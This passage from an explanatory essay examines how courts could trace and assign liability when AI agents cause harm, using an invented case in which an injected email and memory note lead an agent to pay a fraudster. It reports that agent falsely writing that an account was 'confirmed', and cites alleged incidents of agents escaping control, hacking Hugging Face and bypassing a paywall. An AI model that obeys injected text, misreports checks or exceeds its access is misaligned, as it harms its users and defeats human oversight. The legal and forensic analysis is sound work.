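Yao and colleagues found that AgentTracer located the injection point in about 94% of attacks. Every incident in that test involved an attack, so a court can't use this figure as the probability that there was an attack when AgentTracer names a source, which is what it needs to know. A lawyer would therefore be wrong to tell a jury that AgentTracer is 94% likely to be right about this payment.

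The difference can be large. Imagine a tracing tool with the following properties, all of them assumptions:

- Of 1,000 harmful payments by agents, 50 (5%) result from an attack. The other 950 are the agents' own mistakes or software faults.
- When there was an attack, the tool names the right source 94% of the time and otherwise names nothing.
- When there was no attack, it wrongly blames an email or web page 10% of the time.

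| | Tool names a source | Tool names nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| No attack | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 142 | 858 | 1,000 |

The tool finds 94% of the real attacks, but when it names a source, it is right in 47 of 142 cases (33%). The next table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions.

| Share of incidents that involve an attack | Correct accusations if false alarms are 1% | Correct accusations if false alarms are 10% |
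|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 96% | 70% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% |

Nobody has good figures for either quantity. AgentTracer wrongly flagged 3.5% of legitimate links in ordinary logs, but the false-alarm rate per incident could be much higher, because in an incident the agent has already done something its user didn't want.

The 5% is only a starting point for a particular case, because other evidence can change it. In the invented case, the log contains an email with a fraudster's account number, which makes an attack far more likely than in a random incident. The expert should present that evidence separately and not use the tool's benchmark score as a substitute for it.

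Benchmark runs can also differ from the incident in ways that affect accuracy, such as whether the error arose naturally and how far back its cause was. An average over the whole benchmark hides these differences, so an expert should look for results on runs like the one in dispute and, if there are none, test the method on such runs.

### How an expert could measure the error rate

The best approach is to test the whole procedure, including the analyst, on runs where someone else knows the answer:

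1. Build comparable runs with the same model, tools and type of task, and of similar length. Plant a known cause in some of them, such as a false account number in an email, a note or both.
2. Include runs with no planted text that still end in a wrong payment. The cause could be a broken supplier check, or the agent's own misreading of an invoice.
3. Before the analysis starts, write down which texts the analyst may remove, what will replace them, where the reruns begin, how many there will be and what counts as a payment. Give the plan to the other side.
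4. Have a different person prepare the runs and put them in random order, so that the analyst doesn't know which ones contain a planted cause.
5. Count missed causes and false accusations separately, then give the opposing expert everything needed to repeat the work.

Published tests most often lack the runs in step 2. These runs must end in harm, because if the agent caused no harm in any run without a planted text, the analyst could tell the two groups apart from the outcome alone. Planting the text also mustn't leave traces of its own, like those Xu and Gao found in injected errors.

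Measuring a low rate of false accusations takes many runs. If the analyst makes none in 50 runs without a planted cause, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs with no false accusations. Each run needs its own set of reruns, so a full study could easily cost more than the €48,000 in dispute. It would make more sense for an insurer or an industry body to test a procedure once for a common type of agent. An expert in a small case could then cite that study and run a short check on the agent involved.

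Fixing the plan in advance matters because an expert could otherwise make the same email look decisive or irrelevant by trying several restart points and replacement texts and reporting only one. The best protection against this is the opposing expert's access to the model, but that depends on the provider. If the model's safeguards block the reruns, or the provider has withdrawn the model, the other side can criticise the results but can't rerun the tests. A judge would have good reason to give such results less weight, or to exclude them if the party relying on them controls access to the model.

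### Wording the finding

"The fraudster's email caused the agent to pay" is the sentence the company's lawyers would like, but the invented reruns don't support it. Nor can the expert say that the agent believed the change was confirmed, only that it wrote this. A careful finding would keep what the log contains apart from what the reruns measured, and it would state what nobody tested. For the invented case, it could read as follows:

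> The false account number appears in a memory note loaded at step 1 and in an email read at step 6. At step 14 the agent wrote that the change of account was confirmed, but the log contains no check with the supplier before the payment at step 17. The expert restarted the same model version from step 7, using a test copy of the company's systems. With the note and the email both present, the agent paid the false account in 60 of 100 reruns (95% interval 50–69%). With both removed and all later steps regenerated, it did so in 4 of 100 (2–10%), and in those four it found the email again in the test mailbox. Under the test conditions, the two texts together greatly increased the probability of the payment. Removing only one made no difference that 100 reruns could reliably detect, so the expert cannot say which text the agent relied on in the original run, or that either one was necessary.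 The intervals cover only chance variation between reruns, not differences between the test copy and the live systems, and nobody has measured how often this procedure wrongly identifies a text as a cause. The expert did not test the model's training, the payment limit or the missing supplier check, any of which may also have contributed. The expert offers no opinion on legal responsibility.

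## From a traced cause to legal liability

In the invented case, the expert found that two texts together made the payment much more likely. A court could accept that finding and still not know who should bear the €48,000 loss. Liability depends on what people and companies did wrong, so a claimant also has to connect the payment to somebody's carelessness, broken promise or defective product.

### The claims in the invented case

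This section adds a few more invented details to the case. The company bought its agent from a vendor, which wrote the memory system and the payment tool. The agent runs on a model from a separate developer. The company itself set the €50,000 limit for payments without human approval. Paying a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt, so the company still owes the real supplier for the invoice. It therefore wants to recover the money from someone else.

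| Who might bear the loss | Basis | Traced fact that matters most | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster | Fraud | The false account number came from the fraudster's email | Finding the fraudster and the money |
| The company | Its own carelessness, which can reduce what it recovers from others | Nobody had to approve the payment, and nobody confirmed the new account | The vendor or developer has to prove the carelessness |
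| The vendor | Breach of contract or negligence | The memory system saved an unchecked account number, perhaps a weakness the vendor knew about | Contract terms that limit the vendor's liability |
| The model developer | Negligence or a defective product | The model wrote "confirmed" without a check, perhaps after customers had warned the developer about this | No contract with the company, and a purely financial loss |

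Many legal systems restrict negligence claims when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. The company's best claim is therefore probably against the vendor under their contract, and the contract's terms may matter more than any experiment.

The agent's log also can't show what the vendor or the developer knew. For that, the company needs bug reports, test results and customer complaints. The same kind of evidence could hurt the company's own claim if, for example, one of its employees had reported months earlier that the agent kept writing "confirmed" without checking, and the company had ignored the warning.

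In a negligence case, the but-for test applies to the defendant's fault. The court has to imagine the same events with the fault corrected, which may require a different rerun from the ones that identified the texts. The zero in the table is a new invented figure, and the others come from the earlier ablation. With nothing changed, the agent paid in 60 of 100 reruns.

| Alleged fault | What the rerun changes | Payments to the false account |
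|---|---|---|
| The company's mail filter let the email through | Email removed | 55 of 100 |
| The vendor's memory system saved an unchecked number | Note removed | 57 of 100 |
| The vendor's payment tool accepted an unfamiliar account | Tool rejects any account not in the supplier's record | 0 of 100 |
| The company required no second approval | A person has to approve the payment | Depends on the person |

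The company has a far stronger case about the payment tool than about the memory system, although the note is one of the texts the investigation traced. Rerunning the agent isn't enough for the last row, because a busy manager might have looked at an invoice from a familiar supplier and approved it.

### Foreseeability and the fraudster's crime

Negligence generally covers only harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Criminals were sending fake notices of changed bank details long before companies had AI agents, so this kind of loss is easy to foresee. The exact sequence of events usually doesn't have to be foreseeable. A detailed trace can still help a defendant, because showing that the loss involved a note from an earlier run, a matching email and one unfounded word at step 14 can make an ordinary failure look like a freak accident.

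A defendant may also argue that it isn't liable because the fraudster's crime, which came between its own mistake and the loss, was what American lawyers call a superseding cause. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, rejects this argument when the defendant's conduct was careless because such a crime was likely. The instruction to confirm new account numbers exists because fraudsters send false ones, so the argument would probably fail here.

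Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The section expressly allows them to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the invented case came under Californian law, the vendor couldn't use the autonomy defence, but it could use reruns to argue that the harm was mainly due to the company's missing approval step.

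### From rerun rates to the balance of probabilities

In most civil cases, a claimant has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Lawyers and epidemiologists already have a way of getting from two rates to such a probability, the excess fraction:

excess fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is how often the harm occurs with the suspected cause and p₀ is how often it occurs without it. Courts have used this idea in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. A doctor often can't tell by examining a tumour whether a chemical caused it. But if 30 in 10,000 exposed workers get the disease and 10 in 10,000 unexposed workers do, the excess fraction is 20/30, or 67%. It passes 50% whenever exposure more than doubles the risk. When the Daubert case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges required proof that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin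 had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

The table applies the formula to the accounts agent. The last column uses a formula from *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) to give the range of possible answers under weaker assumptions.

| Texts removed | Rate with / without | Excess fraction | Range under weaker assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 60% / 55% | 8% | 8–75% |
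| Note | 60% / 57% | 5% | 5–72% |
| Both | 60% / 4% | 93% | 93–100% |

On these figures, a court could find it more likely than not that the two texts together were necessary for the payment, but it couldn't find this for the email alone.

#### When the fraction is a probability of causation

Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. They show that the excess fraction equals this probability only under two conditions.

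One condition is exogeneity, which means that no other factor affecting the outcome also affects whether the suspected cause is present. Reruns can meet this condition because the investigator decides which ones include the email. Old logs may not meet it. For example, if the agent tends to open emails when it is already unsure about an account, the runs in which it read an email also differ from the others in how unsure the agent was.

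The other condition is monotonicity, which here means that the email never prevents a payment. It could fail if the email's odd wording sometimes made the agent suspicious. The 75% in the table comes from a hypothetical 100 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair have the same random draws, but only one includes the email. The email causes the payment in 45 pairs and prevents it in 40. The payment rate rises by only 5 points, from 55% to 60%, yet the email was necessary in 45 of the 60 runs with the email that ended in payment. It would be strange for an email to have such large opposite effects, but the two rates can't rule it out.

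An excess fraction below 50% doesn't prove that the defendant should win. As *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out, when the risk less than doubles, we can't be sure whether the probability of causation is above or below 50%. The claimant may still lose, because they bear the burden of proof.

Tian and Pearl also describe an invented lawsuit in which the excess fraction is far too low. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 people given a drug die, against 14 in 1,000 people without it, so the excess fraction is 12.5%. Outside the experiment, 1,000 people choose to take the drug and 2 die, while another 1,000 avoid it and 28 die. At the experiment's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 people without the drug, we would expect 28 deaths among these 2,000 people if nobody took it. The people who avoided the drug account for all 28. So the two users who died would have survived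 without it, and the probability of causation is 100%.

#### Objections

Tian and Pearl's method treats probabilities as uncertainty about fixed conditions, such as a patient's genes. They acknowledge that it doesn't work when the outcome is inherently random, as in quantum mechanics. The same problem arises with an agent's run unless someone saved its random draws and the rule for using them.

They also say that a single probability of necessity is too crude for events with several stages. For the accounts agent, for example, the two texts have an excess fraction of 93% in the reruns from step 7 but only 13% in those from step 17. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) shows that information about an intermediate stage can change the possible range for the probability of causation. An agent's log records many intermediate stages, so it might be possible to narrow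 the range for a particular run, although the tracing studies don't attempt this.

A judge may object that rates describe other runs, not this payment. The objection is weaker for agents than for chemicals, because an investigator can restart the same model from the same context, while an epidemiologist compares the claimant with thousands of different people. Even so, writing "93% likely" in a report would suggest more precision than the reruns support.

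### When each of several causes was enough

A court would reach an absurd result if it applied the excess fractions for the email and the note separately. Suppose the mail filter belongs to an outside security firm rather than the company. The firm could cite the email's 8%, the memory system's vendor could cite the note's 5%, and both would escape liability, even though the payments almost disappear when both texts are absent.

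Courts faced this problem in fire cases long before AI. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the railway to be held liable even if the other fire would have done the same damage. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* now treats each act as a factual cause if that act alone would have caused the harm at the same time.

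That would help the company against both firms, but the rule fits an agent imperfectly. Either text alone led to payment in 55–57% of reruns, while a big enough fire always burns the house down. A court would have to decide whether a text that leads to payment just over half the time counts as enough. The expert can't raise the argument without the reruns that removed both texts.

The agent may instead have copied the number from only one text, with nobody able to tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot from one of them hit his eye. California's highest court made each hunter prove that he hadn't fired that shot. The same approach could require the security firm and the vendor to prove which text the agent used. It would suit the original version of the invented case less well, because the company was responsible for the mail filter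 in that version and so may have been careless itself.

### The EU's new product liability rules

A claimant usually has to prove causation even when the defendant has the logs and the model. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), partly changes this. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness.

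The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But several rules make this easier:

- Once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The defendant can ask for the claimant's evidence in the same way.
- If the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
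- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A claimant might need only the log and a modest number of reruns to show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer, which has the model, would then have a reason to run the more demanding experiments to rebut the presumption.

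Under the directive, a third party's act, such as a fraudster's email, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, though the injured person's own fault can. The vendor would count as the agent's manufacturer, and the model developer could be liable for a defective component. If both were liable, the injured person could claim the full amount from either.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be hard to use for hidden instructions in emails, because they are already well known. But a claimant can't prove that a model is defective just by showing that a later one resists such instructions better.

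The company in the invented case almost certainly couldn't claim compensation under the directive, because only natural persons can. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. A consumer whose agent sent their savings to a fraudster might not be covered either, since the list doesn't include financial loss on its own. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs would have a better chance, since the list includes the loss of personal data.

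The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, following a correction to the text in May. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for putting it into national law. Claimants sue under that national law, so they have to check whether their country has met the deadline. Agents already on the market stay under the older rules, and the parties may argue about whether a major update makes an old agent a new product.

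The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. It covered fault-based claims under national law, including claims by businesses and claims for financial loss, so it might have helped the company. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and no equivalent has replaced it.

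### Discovery and lost evidence in the United States

US federal courts give claimants broader access to evidence through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand material from the other. Companies and consumers can both use it. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allow requests for relevant material that isn't legally privileged, if they are proportionate to the case. Rule 34 also lets a party ask to "test, or sample" electronically stored information. That wording gives an expert a reasonable basis for asking to rerun the model, though a €48,000 claim might not justify the cost.

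| | EU directive | US federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the rules | People claiming for the listed kinds of damage | Any party to a civil case |
| What they can obtain | Necessary and proportionate evidence that the defendant has | Relevant, proportionate material, including from outsiders by subpoena |
| If the defendant withholds evidence | The court presumes a defect | The court can order disclosure and punish disobedience |
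| If the defendant has lost electronic evidence | Unclear if the defendant no longer has it | Rule 37(e) applies if a duty to preserve it already existed |

Under Rule 37(e), a court can act if a party that expected or faced a lawsuit lost electronic information because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

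Neither system offers much help when a company routinely deleted its logs before anyone expected a claim. If a vendor keeps logs for 30 days and the fraud emerges on day 40, the vendor has probably broken no duty under Rule 37(e) and has no logs to disclose under the directive. Promptly asking the vendor and the model developer in writing to preserve the records would make it much harder for them to say later that they didn't expect a dispute.

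### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

The first big cases about agents put little weight on why an individual agent acted. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately left out safeguards used in its public products, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

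The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies sought, including court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Even if a court counted each of about 700 agents' roles as a separate violation, the penalties would come to only $1.75 million per defendant, so the court orders and the claim for profits could matter far more.

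OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Tracing could strengthen or weaken several of California's claims. To test whether the missing safeguards led to the attack, an expert could restart the agents with those safeguards switched on and count how often they still attacked. If the rate barely changed, OpenAI could argue that leaving out the safeguards made no difference. A claim that OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner depends more on the timeline, and the missing action times in the transcripts could make that timeline hard to establish. Proving the allegation that OpenAI misled the public requires company documents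 rather than tracing.

Access is already in dispute. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the case reaches discovery, a judge may have to decide whether outside experts can run the research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

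A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit. LASST argues that it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

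LASST relies on a California anti-hacking law that covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI is "both the developer and deployer" of the AI, so there is no separate vendor or customer to blame. LASST also cites the ban on blaming an autonomous AI as a defence. But removing that defence doesn't settle what "knowingly" means here. Even if the agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the access as unauthorised, the court would still have to decide whether this bears on what OpenAI knew.

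In November, four other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, with LASST and its law firm among their lawyers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists varied incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent bypassing a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. It alleges that the companies know there is no reliable way to control their systems.

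That allegation makes causation harder to prove. If no reliable method of control exists, the companies can reply that better safeguards might not have prevented these incidents. The claimants then have to make the much larger claim that building or running such systems was itself wrongful. Tracing each incident could show which ones had an ordinary cause, such as a configuration error, that a careful company would have fixed.

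### Liability without detailed tracing

Strict liability would avoid many of these disputes. It makes whoever supplies or runs an agent pay for certain kinds of harm the agent causes, even if they were careful. If the accounts agent had sent €48,000 of a client's money to the fraudster, the client would need only the payment record and proof that the agent made the payment. Nobody would have to show whether the agent relied on the email or the note.

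Strict liability is attractive for small losses because a proper set of blind tests could cost more than €48,000. It also protects victims who can't get the logs, and it gives companies a reason to reduce the harm their agents do in ways a court might never require, such as using an agent for fewer payments. Under a negligence rule, companies have a reason to take only the precautions that a claimant can identify and prove. Claimants are already trying strict liability in other AI cases. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which doesn't concern an agent's actions, pleads strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, alongside negligence.

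The main objection to strict liability is that a careful vendor would pay for harm it couldn't have prevented. It would pass the cost on to all its customers, including those who check every payment. Customers might also take fewer precautions if someone else always paid. A company that lets an agent pay €50,000 without approval should arguably bear some of the risk, so a sensible strict liability rule would still reduce compensation when the victim was partly at fault. Small developers might be unable to afford insurance. The nonprofits' complaint also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Making a company liable for more than it can pay gives victims little extra protection.

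Strict liability also wouldn't remove every question about causation. Under the EU directive, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove a defect and a causal link, unless a court presumes them. Even if a rule dropped the defect requirement too, the claimant would still have to show that the agent caused the harm, which could be difficult if an employee had also approved the payment.

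The case for strict liability seems strong when the agent harms clients or other outsiders who never chose it, but it is weaker between two businesses because they can agree by contract, in advance, who bears which losses and at what price.

If an outsider recovers the full amount from the vendor, the vendor may try to recover part of it from the model developer, as the EU directive allows under national law. The two companies could argue over the same note, email and reruns, but the outsider would already have been paid, and the companies have the best access to the evidence.
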